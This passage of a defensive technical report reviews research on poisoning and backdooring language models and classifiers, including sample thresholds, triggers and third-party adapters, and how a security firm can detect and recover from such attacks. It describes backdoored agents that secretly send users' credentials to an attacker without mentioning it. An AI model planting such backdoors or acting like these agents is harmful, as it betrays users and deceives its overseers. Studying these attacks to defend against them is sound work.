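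Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack. The researchers fitted an equation to the results:

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β),

where n is the total number of training examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. By this equation, an attacker who wants an 80% success rate needs about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other equations could fit the same data, so these figures are only a guide.

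They also used harmless-looking variations on the trigger to test whether the backdoor was selective. In one model trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, 96% of harmful requests with the trigger succeeded. The model refused all harmful requests without the trigger and 93% of those with a similar phrase. Karlsen and Eilertsen's study lacks this kind of evidence.

The number of poisoned examples needed also depended on the training settings. The team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German after a trigger, and needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to achieve a success rate above 80%. When they varied the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) on a set of 1,000 examples, the number needed ranged from 20 at the highest setting to 90 at the lowest. A firm could make poisoning somewhat harder by lowering the learning rate, but its model would also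 learn more slowly from genuine verdicts.

Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, found a similar threshold with harmless training answers. They added a trigger word to harmful requests and gave "Sure" as the whole answer, so a reviewer searching the answers for dangerous text would have found none. After about 50 such examples, the models almost always answered "Sure" to new requests with the trigger. The Llama models often went on to provide the harmful content, while GPT-3.5 usually stopped after "Sure". The threshold stayed at around 50 for training sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and for models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

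*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea that the count matters but puts the number much higher. The researchers fine-tuned models to work as software agents, which carry out tasks by running commands. When the system date was in 2026, the poisoned agent added a command that sent the user's credentials to an outside address, and it didn't mention this in its reply.

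The researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 in 161 separate runs, varying the amounts of clean and poisoned data. They counted the backdoor as learned if it worked on at least 90% of requests with the trigger. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that level, even when those examples made up almost half of the data, and runs commonly reached it only with about 1,000 or more. Near the threshold, the results depended heavily on chance. Four runs with identical data and almost identical losses had success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%, so the loss did not show whether the model had learned the backdoor.

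Clean data did affect whether the backdoor stayed hidden. Among models that learned the backdoor, 31 of 36 ran the malicious command on at most 2% of ordinary requests when poisoned examples didn't outnumber clean ones, compared with 7 of 27 when they did. Karlsen and Eilertsen used far more clean alerts than poisoned ones, so if their models collapsed, the cause was probably something other than a lack of clean data, such as the large majority of "benign" labels.

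The other challenge to the 250-document figure comes from pre-training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted documents meant to make an agent download and run an attacker's program. They used 2,500 documents among 100 billion tokens, ten times the number that had been enough to make a model output gibberish, but the backdoor worked on only 1.4% of test requests. This was a single training run, but it is a good reason not to assume that 250 documents are enough for every backdoor.

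| Study | Stage | Behaviour after the trigger | Poisoned samples | Amount of training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Pre-training | Gibberish | 250 enough, 100 too few | 6 to 260 billion tokens |
| Souly and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Answers in German | 50 to 90 | 1,000 to 100,000 examples |
| Tan and colleagues | Fine-tuning | "Sure", often followed by harmful content | About 50 | 1,000 to 10,000 examples |
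| Pallakonda and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Hidden theft of credentials | 750 to 1,000 | 795 to 3,181 clean examples, plus the poisoned ones |
| Hu and colleagues | Pre-training | Runs an attacker's program | 2,500 worked on 1.4% of requests | 100 billion tokens |

Changing a one-word verdict seems closer to answering "Sure" than to writing out a complete command, so a triage backdoor might need only tens of examples. Nobody in these studies tested this on alerts. If the estimate is right, the firm gains little by adding clean data to dilute poisoned samples, and should focus on controlling who can add even a few dozen samples.

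### Backdoors that survive later training

The evidence is mixed on whether fine-tuning on the firm's own alerts removes a backdoor that someone has already planted by poisoning the base model.

When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack success rate to almost zero. The firm's analysts record about 5,600 verdicts a month, so collecting 100,000 would take a year and a half. Training aimed directly at the unwanted behaviour needed fewer examples. After the team had given GPT-3.5 a backdoor that made it switch to German, 50 to 100 examples of German questions with English answers weakened the backdoor considerably but didn't remove it.

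The firm can target its training this way only if it knows what the backdoor does. Hu and colleagues tested the harder case, in which the developer suspects nothing. They trained models of three sizes from scratch on text that was 0.1% poisoned, then used clean data to turn them into command-line agents. This later training included worked examples, people's preferences between answers, and automatically scored practice tasks.

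The team compared two triggers. One was an unusual string of characters that an attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on Anthropic's computers. After all the clean training, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of requests with the file-path trigger and 10.5% of those with the unusual string. The rates for a single attempt would be lower.

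Larger models were more vulnerable. With the everyday trigger, the success rate rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion. Poisoned documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose worked much better than sample conversations that demonstrated it, which succeeded only 3.2% of the time on the 4-billion-parameter model. The researchers suggest that later training overwrites a model's habits of replying more easily than something it has learned as fact.

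These results don't necessarily contradict those of Souly and colleagues, because Hu's team used much more poison and its clean training was not designed to correct the behaviour. For the firm, the effect of clean training depends largely on whether the trigger occurs in its own alerts. If the trigger is an everyday file path, analysts may have recorded correct verdicts on alerts that contain it, and those would teach the model to ignore it. They are much less likely to have recorded verdicts on alerts that contain a rare string.

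Using an adapter may make a backdoor harder to remove. LoRA leaves the original weight matrix W unchanged, so any backdoor in W remains. The adapter can counteract it on the kinds of alert in the firm's training data, but the original behaviour can return if the firm later removes or replaces the adapter.

Experiments in the survey by Li and colleagues are another reason to avoid general rules. Attacks that edit weights directly worked on older models but were much less effective on recent ones. A backdoor that had reportedly carried over almost perfectly between languages in larger models failed completely in models with 1 billion to 4 billion parameters. Defences designed for one phase of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from another. A supplier's claim to have tested for backdoors therefore means little unless the supplier names the model and the attacks.

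### Adapters from other people

Public model libraries offer adapters as well as complete models. An adapter already trained on security alerts could save the firm weeks of work, but an attacker who publishes one controls all of its training data, labels and settings.

SilentCall shows that such an attacker can add a backdoor with little effect on ordinary requests. Pallakonda and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning to train backdoors as LoRA adapters. The resulting agents stole credentials on at least 99.6% of requests with the trigger and at most 0.6% of those without it. On ordinary requests, they chose the right command about as often as models fine-tuned on clean data.

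Combining adapters doesn't dependably remove a backdoor. If the firm adds its own adapter to a downloaded one, the layer uses

W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂,

where B₁A₁ comes from the publisher and B₂A₂ from the firm. Both changes affect every alert. Tan and colleagues cite earlier work in which malicious adapters kept their backdoors after researchers merged them with harmless ones. Merging also makes it harder to undo a mistake, because the firm can no longer delete the bad adapter as a separate file. It should keep an untouched copy of the base model for that reason.

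A team with 33,000 alerts a month probably has enough data to train its own adapter. Doing so would let it rely on one fewer supplier whose training data it cannot practically examine.

### Checking a downloaded model

Before it fine-tunes anything, the firm can check where the files came from and whether anyone has changed them.

1. **Trace the origin.** List everyone who trained or changed the model. For Cisco's security model, the list includes Meta, which trained the original, and Cisco. It may also include a volunteer who compressed the model to run on smaller computers. Pallakonda and colleagues warn about this last group, because many people run compressed copies and whoever makes one can add a backdoor. The firm should download from the original publisher and do any compression itself.
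2. **Verify the signature.** A publisher can calculate a short fingerprint of a file and sign it with a private key. If anyone changes the file, the fingerprint no longer matches. Where the publisher offers only a fingerprint, the firm should get it from a different place than the file, since someone who can replace one may be able to replace both.
3. **Compare it with its base.** If an adapter is meant for unmodified Llama 3.1, the firm should download Llama from Meta and ignore any copy that comes with the adapter. If someone offers a complete model as "Llama with only these layers changed", the firm can check that the other layers are identical to Meta's.

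A valid signature doesn't show how the publisher trained the model. In SilentCall, the publisher is the attacker and would sign the poisoned file. An honest publisher could also sign a model without knowing that its training text contained poisoned documents.

Comparing a fully fine-tuned model with its base is harder, because clean fine-tuning also changes the weights. Pallakonda and colleagues used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to measure how far the values in each weight matrix had shifted. This statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For each model, they took the highest statistic across its weight matrices.

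| Model | After clean fine-tuning | After poisoned fine-tuning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 |

The poisoned version had shifted further than the clean one in both cases, but the clean 8B model had shifted about four times as far as the poisoned 4B model, so no single threshold would separate clean models from poisoned ones. The researchers could interpret the numbers only because they had trained a clean version with the same settings and conversations, minus the poisoned half. The firm usually won't have a publisher's data or exact settings. The researchers consider the method practical for companies that host models, but they haven't tested how well it works when the settings don't quite match.

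They had more success with two methods that examine the model's behaviour. The first runs the model at a high temperature, which makes its choice of words more random. At the highest setting, the poisoned agents produced the malicious command on 2% to 4% of ordinary requests, while clean ones never did so in 12,000 attempts. The second inspects each command before it runs. A small classifier followed by a language model caught every malicious command and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones, although all the malicious commands in the test were the same.

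Both methods depend on recognising a command that a clean model would not be expected to produce. They would help if the firm let its triage model run commands, but they would do little against a backdoor that closes alerts, because most alerts are benign and a clean model would close them too.

Ordinary benchmarks don't help much in detecting poisoning either. The models poisoned by Hu and colleagues scored within one point of clean ones on general tests. Purpose-built tests have often been narrow. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for detecting poisoned language models, lists five earlier benchmarks, none of which varied the trigger's position in the text.

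For triage, the firm can instead run the downloaded model and one from an unrelated supplier on several weeks of past alerts, and have analysts examine the alerts that only the downloaded model would close. Grouping these alerts by user and host could expose a blind spot like the one Karlsen and Eilertsen tried to create. The comparison works only if the trigger occurs in those weeks of alerts and the other model doesn't have the same backdoor, so the two should not share a base model.

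## Filtering, testing and recovering from poisoned training data

Some planted samples will get past the checks on feeds and verdicts, so the engineering firm should train each new model as if its data contained a few. It can discard suspicious samples, train in a way that limits what a few samples can do, and test the result before release. It also needs a way to recover if an attack succeeds.

### Four filters

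The most direct way to filter training data is to measure the harm each sample does. Reject On Negative Impact, the spam-filter defence from 2008, discards any sample that lowers a small model's score on trusted messages. This works only if a single sample does measurable damage and the damage shows up on the trusted messages. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) describes poisoning as a group effect, in which an attack needs a critical mass of planted samples and each one contributes little. If 50 alerts together teach the triage model to ignore an intrusion, removing one would probably change little. The firm could instead test batches, such as everything one source sent in a month, which would also avoid 33,000 separate trials.

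In loss-based filtering, the firm trains a model on all the data, discards the samples with the highest loss (the largest prediction errors) and trains again. An attack mislabelled "benign" should have a high loss. Planted samples with correct labels don't stand out this way, and neither do mislabelled ones once the model has learned them. If the set contains a hundred near-identical alerts with the same wrong verdict, the model learns to predict that verdict and their loss falls. The filter may also discard a genuine attack that is unlike anything else in the set, because its loss stays high.

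Spectral signatures look for a group of samples that the model represents differently from the rest. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) sets out the procedure for models that process program code, and it works the same way for alerts:

1. Train a model on all the data. For each sample, record its representation, the list of numbers that one of the model's last layers computes from it.
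2. For each label, average the representations of all samples with that label, and subtract this average r̄ from each representation r.
3. Find the direction v in which the remaining differences vary most.
4. Give each sample the score ((r − r̄)·v)², discard the highest-scoring samples and retrain.

This works only if the planted samples lie far from the genuine ones. If they make up a share p of a label's samples and lie a distance d from the rest, they add p(1 − p)d² to the variance in that direction. With p at 1%, d has to be about ten standard deviations for them to add as much variance as the genuine samples already have. At shorter distances, v is likely to follow some ordinary difference between genuine samples, and the filter then discards the wrong samples.

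The filter introduced in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) removed most or all of the planted images in that paper's tests. It brought errors on images with the trigger to within 1% of the rate for a cleanly trained model. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tried the filter on planted images that closely resembled genuine ones. The researchers gave the filter the class to search, which held 800 images, 100 of them planted. It picked out 135 images, but for most pairs of classes none of these were planted. Choosing 135 images at random would have found about 17 planted ones, so the planted images must have looked more typical than many genuine ones.

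Results on malware are no better. Shan and colleagues used spectral signatures to look for the files planted in EMBER to create a clean-label backdoor. The method found 15.1% of them, and only 2.1% of the files it flagged were planted. Against a simple image backdoor, it had found 92.4% of the planted images, and 95.3% of the images it flagged were planted.

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) is based on the idea that a model can classify planted and genuine samples the same way for different reasons. The method trains a model on the untrusted data, takes the last hidden layer's outputs for all samples with a given label, and reduces these outputs to a few dimensions. It then uses k-means, a standard grouping algorithm, to divide them into two clusters, one of which should contain the planted samples.

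*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that k-means produces two clusters whether or not anyone has poisoned the data. Among the firm's harmless alerts, it might simply separate failed logins from large file transfers. The survey adds that planted and genuine samples don't separate well when the trigger is subtle.

An attacker who makes planted samples resemble normal data therefore weakens all of these filters. Yang and colleagues give this as the reason six defences performed poorly against Bi-Iocane. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (2024) describes a defence designed for security classifiers. It works with any type of model and needs no separate clean dataset, and the paper reports lower attack success with few false positives. That makes it a better candidate for the firm's malware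 classifier than a method borrowed from image recognition.

The firm would do better to use any filter's scores to choose which samples an analyst reviews than to delete samples automatically. Discarding the most suspicious 5% of a month's 33,000 alerts would remove 1,650, nearly all of them genuine and many of them the rare cases that a local model is supposed to learn.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

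Another approach is to accept that some planted samples will remain and limit what they can change. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divide the training data into k parts and train a separate model on each. A hash function, a fixed calculation on the sample, assigns each sample to a part, so adding one sample never moves another. All k models then classify each new input, and the most common verdict becomes the final one.

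Each planted sample enters one part, affects one model and can change one vote. Suppose 40 of 50 models call an alert malicious and 10 call it harmless. In the worst case, every planted sample moves a vote from "malicious" to "harmless", which narrows the gap of 30 by two. After 15 such moves, the vote stands at 25 each. In general, if the winning verdict has a votes and the runner-up has b, the verdict is safe against

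(a − b) / 2

planted samples, rounded down. The firm also needs a rule for ties. If it treats a tied alert as malicious, the verdict in this example survives 15 planted samples, whereas a 40-to-10 verdict of "harmless" survives only 14.

This guarantee holds however well the attacker disguises the samples. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the trigger doesn't already fool a cleanly trained model. Changing an existing sample counts as two changes, because it can remove a sample from one part and add a new one to another. But if the firm leaves the verdict out of the hash, an intruder who changes a verdict in the ticket system affects only one part.

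With five parts, even a unanimous verdict is guaranteed safe against only two planted samples. Yang and colleagues tested this defence with five parts and 6,000 planted files, 100 for each of 60 targets. All 6,000 count towards the limit, so the guarantee did not apply, and the attack's success rate fell only from 92% to 86%. The hash spreads planted files roughly evenly, so each model was trained on about 20 variants of every target in a fifth of the data, which left the poisoning rate unchanged. Covering even 100 planted samples would take at least 200 parts and a unanimous vote.

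More parts mean less data for each model. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German road signs (GTSRB). The last column gives the number of planted images at which the vote is still guaranteed to be correct for half of the test images.

| Dataset | Parts | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Planted images tolerated |
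|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |
| GTSRB | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Ordinary networks trained on all of CIFAR-10 classify more than 90% of images correctly, so tolerating nine planted images lowers accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Splitting the data into more parts also reduces the protection beyond a certain point, because the weak models' predictions differ and the gap between the votes narrows.

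Partitioned training could reduce accuracy less for a fine-tuned model. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues, from an unproven conjecture, that it comes close to the best possible protection if the underlying learner needs very little data. Levine and Feizi also tested a variant for attackers who can change only labels, in which all the models shared features learned from the unlabelled images. With 250 parts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at 90%, and the method tolerated 124 changed labels. The firm's adapters would similarly share a base model, but a backdoor in that model would affect every vote, and the guarantee wouldn't cover it.

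The vote also suppresses genuine patterns that are rare. If the data is split into 50 parts, a new kind of attack that appears in three training alerts reaches at most three models, and the other 47 can outvote them. Any method that limits each record's influence has some version of this problem, including differential privacy, whose main purpose is confidentiality.

The firm can decide what the hash depends on. If the hash uses only the user named in the alert, every alert about Alice goes to the same part, so 100 mislabelled alerts about her can change only one vote. The guarantee is then measured in users instead of alerts. But 49 of the 50 models would learn nothing about Alice's ordinary work, and an attacker who can put any name in an alert could still get poisoned alerts into every part.

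Computing power is a minor concern at this scale. Together, the 50 adapters train on the same amount of data as a single adapter would, and running 1,090 alerts a day through all 50 would take 54,500 model runs, or one every 1.6 seconds.

### Testing users, machines and senders separately

Overall accuracy can hide a targeted backdoor completely. Suppose the poisoned triage model closes every alert about one of the firm's 2,000 employees, and the firm tests it on 1,000 malicious alerts, each equally likely to concern any employee. The chance that none of them concerns the affected one is

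(1 − 1/2,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.61.

About 61% of the time, the test contains no alerts that would trigger the backdoor. If it contains one, the detection rate falls by 0.1 percentage points, which nobody would notice. The firm would need about 6,000 malicious alerts for a 95% chance of including at least one that involves the employee linked to the backdoor, and its analysts confirm only 88 a day.

Grouping real test alerts by employee doesn't solve this, because the groups are too small. The triage model wrongly closes two of 90 true alerts on a normal day. At that rate, with three test alerts per employee, around 130 employees would have at least one missed attack by chance, and it would be hard to identify the one affected by the poisoning.

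The firm can instead make its own test alerts by changing the employee's name in real ones. It takes 20 alerts from confirmed attacks and makes a copy of each for all 2,000 employees, replacing the name everywhere it occurs, including in email addresses and folder paths. At half a second per alert, the 40,000 alerts take less than six hours to run. A clean model should give nearly the same verdicts for everyone, so if it closed 16 of the 20 alerts for one employee, that employee would stand out.

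| Field to change | What to try | Why a difference may be innocent |
|---|---|---|
| User | Every employee and service account | Administrators legitimately run tools that would be suspicious elsewhere |
| Host | Every computer and server name | The backup server really does send large amounts of data at night |
| Process | Names and folders of programs the firm uses | Changing the program can change what the alert means |
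| Sender (for the mail filter) | Every domain that has written to the firm in the past year | Some suppliers send invoices that look like phishing |

The system date is also worth varying in tests, because the agents in the SilentCall experiments stole credentials only when it was in 2026. Repeating the 20 attacks with the system date set to various points over the next two years adds very little work.

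These tests work only for triggers that the firm thinks to try. If the trigger is a particular user on a particular computer, 2,000 users and 2,500 computers make five million pairs, and testing each pair on a single alert would take 29 days. Testing arbitrary strings would take far longer, because there are 2.8 trillion eight-character strings of lower-case letters and digits.

However, a trigger planted in the firm's own data must appear in those data, which narrows the search. The firm can list every string that appears in at least ten training alerts and only in those with the verdict "benign", then insert each string into the 20 confirmed attacks. If there are 3,000 such strings, this takes one more night. The search would miss a trigger that combines ordinary values in an unusual way, like Severi's blended one. It also can't find a backdoor in the downloaded base model, whose trigger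 may never have appeared in the firm's records.

### Scanning and pruning a trained model

Some methods search the trained model without a list of candidates. For each label, Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest change that makes inputs from other classes receive that label, and treats the label as suspicious if the change is unusually small. This depends on the trigger being small. It also relies on comparing labels with one another, and a detector with only two labels, "malicious" and "harmless", offers little to compare. Spelter's method avoids the second problem by comparing the suspect model with a distilled baseline.

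Shan and colleagues adapted Neural Cleanse to find planted training samples by their resemblance to the trigger it recovers. The adapted version found 96.6% of the planted samples in the simple image attack, but it recovered no trigger for the EMBER backdoor and so found none of the planted files.

Fine-pruning removes the neurons that clean inputs don't activate, on the assumption that a backdoor uses spare capacity. The same team doubts that specific behaviour is located in specific neurons. If the trigger's effect depends on neurons that also recognise ordinary malware, pruning will either leave the backdoor in place or damage the detector. Pruning might still suit a supplier's model that the firm can't retrain. Deleting the firm's own triage adapter is simpler and more certain than pruning it.

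### Releasing a model that the firm can withdraw

A firm should first run a new model beside the old one without acting on the new model's verdicts. Analysts already review the alerts that the old model leaves open, so when the new model would close one of these, the firm only has to compare its verdict with the analyst's. The extra reviews come from alerts that the old model closes and the new one would leave open. If there are ten of these a day, checking them for a week takes about six hours and may reveal mistakes that the old model has been making.

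A backdoor stays hidden during that week unless the attacker uses it. If the poisoned data entered several months ago, both models may have the same fault, so the first model the firm trusted belongs in this comparison too.

With each release, the firm should store the exact training data, the fingerprint of the base model, the adapter, the training settings and the test results, and sign the set. The training data matter more than the adapters, because without the data the firm can go back to an old model but can't find out what went wrong or build a clean replacement.

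Rolling back means loading an older adapter, which takes minutes, but choosing the right one is harder. If the firm finds in June that an attacker started planting alerts in March, it has to return to an adapter that it trained before March. That adapter will not have been trained on the attacks of the past three months, so the firm should cover the most important of these with rules until it has a new model.

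The poisoned model may also have closed alerts from a real intrusion. It closed about 82,000 alerts over those three months. The firm can run them through the older adapter and have analysts review the ones it would have left open. If those make up 1% of the total, the review takes about 68 hours, or a day and a half for the whole team. The firm should start immediately after the rollback, because an intruder may still be in the network.

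### Tracing an attack back to its samples

Once the firm knows of one input that the model misjudged, it can look for the training samples responsible. Shan and colleagues describe a method that starts with all the training data and removes innocent groups until only the planted samples remain:

1. For each training sample, estimate how it affects the model's weights. The method calculates how the weights of the last layer would change if the model had to give equal probabilities to all labels for that sample, as if it had learned nothing from it.
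2. Divide the samples into two clusters with similar effects.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model to forget one cluster while keeping the rest.
4. Give the copy the misjudged input. If it is at least as confident in the wrong verdict as before, the forgotten cluster was innocent, and the search continues without it.
5. Repeat with the remaining samples until no innocent cluster is left.

The test in step 4 gives a clear signal. In one image attack, the loss for the wrong answer was 0.09 (a probability of about 91%). Forgetting an innocent cluster lowered the loss to 0.02 (a probability of 98%), while forgetting a cluster of planted samples raised it to 6.91 (0.1%).

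On the EMBER backdoor, the method found 98.2% of the planted files, and 99.2% of the files it identified were planted. It searched 600,000 training files in 58 minutes on a machine with one graphics processor. Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, it found at least 96.8% of the planted samples. The samples it missed seem to matter little. When the team reran one attack without the missed samples, its success rate fell by 0.08%, compared with 1.02% when they removed the same number of planted samples at random.

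The malware result has two weaknesses. First, the trigger changed 128 features, while Severi's tool could reliably change only 17 in working programs, and planted files with a smaller trigger may be harder to separate from genuine ones. Second, the team left the malware backdoor out of its tests of attackers who try to hide from the search. In those tests, the attackers' countermeasures reduced the search's performance by less than four percentage points. The experiments covered image and malware classifiers, so the firm would have to adapt the method before using it on a language model.

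In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) address the related case in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. They search for the participants who poisoned the model.

Tracing can begin only after someone notices a wrong verdict, and it works only if poisoning caused that verdict, rather than evasion or an ordinary error. It is mainly useful for finding the source of the poisoned data. If the planted alerts all came through one supplier or one analyst's account, the firm can close that route and distrust everything else that came through it.

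### Retraining or unlearning

After finding planted samples, the firm can retrain without them or use approximate unlearning on the existing weights. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier and on GPT-2, an older language model that they had fine-tuned on film reviews. The conditions were generous, as each method received a complete list of the poisoned samples and up to a tenth of the computing used in the original training.

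None of the eight methods matched retraining across the attacks, though some worked reasonably well against crude ones. One attack used 750 poisoned images to lower the image classifier's overall accuracy to 81.7%. Further training on the clean images raised it to 87.7%, compared with 89.2% for retraining, but this approach typically failed against attacks on specific images. Another method, which reverses the training steps for the poisoned samples, left the classifier guessing at random.

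The team proposes two reasons. Poisoned samples move the weights further than ordinary samples do, so undoing their effect takes more steps than is practical for an unlearning method. Poisoned samples also move the weights in directions that clean samples hardly affect, so further training on clean data doesn't reverse the change. Experiments on simpler models supported both explanations.

Membership inference, a standard check, suggested that most of the unlearning methods had removed the samples. But when the team repeated the test with samples to which it had added random noise, the unlearned models still responded to that noise. If a supplier claims to have unlearned poisoned data, the firm should therefore ask the supplier to show that the attack itself fails on the new model.

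Later work qualifies this result. *MUBox* (2025) again found that success depended heavily on the type of attack and its settings, even when the model's owner knew which samples were poisoned. One method preserved accuracy with 2,500 poisoned images but not with 5,000.

Retraining is less effective when the firm has found only some of the planted samples, because the new model is still trained on the rest. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* tested attacks that manipulated 1% of the training data and found that removing 80% of the manipulated samples before retraining was not enough to undo the harm. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods also degrade rapidly below 80%.

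The number of poisoned examples left in the data probably matters more than the share the firm has found. The equation that Souly and colleagues fitted to their fine-tuning experiments gives a rough estimate, although they studied a different behaviour. For a set of 33,000 examples, it predicts that an attack using 50 poisoned examples would succeed 86% of the time. If the firm finds 40 of them, the predicted success rate falls to about 9%. If the attacker plants 200 and the firm finds the same share, 80%, the 40 that remain would still give a success rate of 84%.

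One unlearning method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, weakens the weights that matter most to the known poisoned samples. It removed a simple backdoor when only 10% of the poisoned samples had been identified. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, developed a version that reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested the original method, and it failed against subtler attacks, so it may depend on the poisoned samples sharing an obvious trigger.

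Removing some samples can trigger an attack. In *Hidden Poison*, the attacker plants two groups of samples whose effects largely cancel out, so the model behaves normally. The attacker then asks for one group to be deleted, and the other takes effect. The firm could trigger such an attack itself by deleting only the alerts that look suspicious.

The firm should retrain its triage adapter from a clean base model and leave out everything from the compromised source, including samples that look harmless. Retraining one adapter on a few tens of thousands of alerts takes little compute, so the firm has little reason to use unlearning, which is meant to avoid retraining. Unlearning makes more sense for a supplier that would otherwise have to retrain a very large model.

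### An order of work for the firm

The firm can fit the routine steps into its monthly retraining. The costs below use the assumptions of the running example.

| Step | What it costs |
|---|---|
| 1. Store and sign the month's data, the base model's fingerprint and the training settings | A few days to set up, then minutes a month, plus storage |
| 2. Rank new samples by loss and have an analyst look at the top 50 | About four hours a month |
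| 3. Train the adapter, then run the fixed test set and the alerts with changed fields | Two or three nights of computing and half a day to examine differences |
| 4. Run the new model beside the old one for a week | Six hours of extra review and a week's delay |
| 5. Release it and keep all earlier adapters | Almost nothing, plus an hour twice a year to practise a rollback |

The delay in step 4 is the largest drawback. If the triage model goes out of date at the rate assumed earlier for the detector, releasing each version a week later would cause it to wrongly close about 25 more attacks every four weeks. A firm facing a fast-moving threat could shorten the comparison to two days, but the check would be weaker.

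Partitioned training can wait until these steps run reliably. It is the only method here with a guarantee, but splitting the data into 50 parts would protect the firm against at most 25 planted alerts and make the model slower to learn from rare attacks. It would better suit a narrower model, such as one that only sorts reported mail, because such a model has plentiful examples and strangers supply most of them.

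If an attack gets through, the order changes, because the firm has to protect the network before it repairs the model:

1. Stop automatic closing and return to an adapter from before the first suspect sample. This takes minutes, but until automatic closing resumes, the analysts face about 1,090 alerts a day and have time for roughly half of them.
2. Run the alerts that the poisoned model closed through the older adapter and review the differences, which takes about 68 hours for three months of alerts.
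3. Resume automatic closing with the older adapter if it passes the tests with changed fields, including one based on the alert that revealed the attack.
4. Trace the planted samples to their source and close that route. This may take days, especially if the firm has to adapt a tracing method to its language model.
5. Retrain without anything from that source, and repeat the monthly tests before release. If the source was one of the six analysts, the firm loses about a sixth of its verdicts for the period and may have to label some of those alerts again.

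## Keeping confidential training records from leaking

The engineering firm keeps a signed copy of its training data so that it can recover from poisoning. It can restrict access to that copy, but the triage model may have memorised parts of the same data, and people who query the model may be able to extract them.

### How a model memorises an address

A language model can predict most of an alert from general patterns, such as "login" following "failed". It cannot work out from such patterns that the firm's design server has the address 10.44.7.19, so it can lower its loss on those tokens only by memorising them.

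Suppose the address takes up eight tokens. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 10%, it will produce the whole address about once in 100 million attempts. If training raises each probability to 95%, it will do so 66% of the time.

*Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that fine-tuned models leak more than pre-trained ones because developers typically use each pre-training document only once but go through the much smaller fine-tuning dataset several times. Models fine-tuned with LoRA adapters leak less than fully fine-tuned ones, although stronger attacks may reduce that advantage.

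An attacker can extract a record by giving the model the start of it and letting the model continue. The firm writes out every alert in the same format, so anyone who has seen one alert knows roughly how the others begin. The attacker also has to tell memorised text from invented text, and the model's probabilities help. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, fine-tuned two small models on emails and asked them for phone numbers. A randomly chosen correct number had a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one about 91% of the time.

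Memorisation also depends on which tokens the loss covers. If it covers only the verdict, training doesn't directly reward the model for predicting the address in the alert, but if it also covers the alert text, the model is trained to predict every address in the dataset.

### What an intruder could learn

Internal addresses, open ports, unpatched software versions and employees' email addresses would help an intruder choose a target. An intruder could find many of these by scanning the network, but a scan is likely to trigger alerts, while a question to an internal model may look like ordinary work.

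Past alerts and analysts' notes also contain information that a scan would not find:

- which earlier intrusions the firm noticed, and what gave them away;
- which service accounts have access to many machines;
- which old machines cannot run the firm's protection software;
- which alerts analysts routinely close, and for what reason.

An attacker could infer some of these habits by copying the detector's decisions, but an analyst may have spelled out the reason in a note. The firm can change a leaked password in minutes but may need a year to replace an unprotected machine.

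### Leakage from threat reports

In *CTIGuardian*, Batan Arachchige, Vatsalan and colleagues (2025) measured leakage from models trained on security text. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7B separately on two datasets, making 14 passes through each. They trained one model to name the software vulnerability that a description referred to, using 5,093 records from public reports on hacking groups. They trained the other to name attack techniques, using 12,945 sentences from threat reports.

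The researchers removed sensitive items from the training text, used pieces of what remained as prompts, and had the models generate up to 256 tokens. They then counted how many of the sensitive items in the training set appeared in the output.

| Sensitive item | Vulnerability model | Technique model |
|---|---|---|
| IP addresses | 13.54% | 12.15% |
| Email addresses | 13.64% | 12.90% |
| Domain names | 15.5% | 21.92% |
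| Port numbers | 19.23% | 18.46% |
| Software versions | 19.35% | 20.43% |

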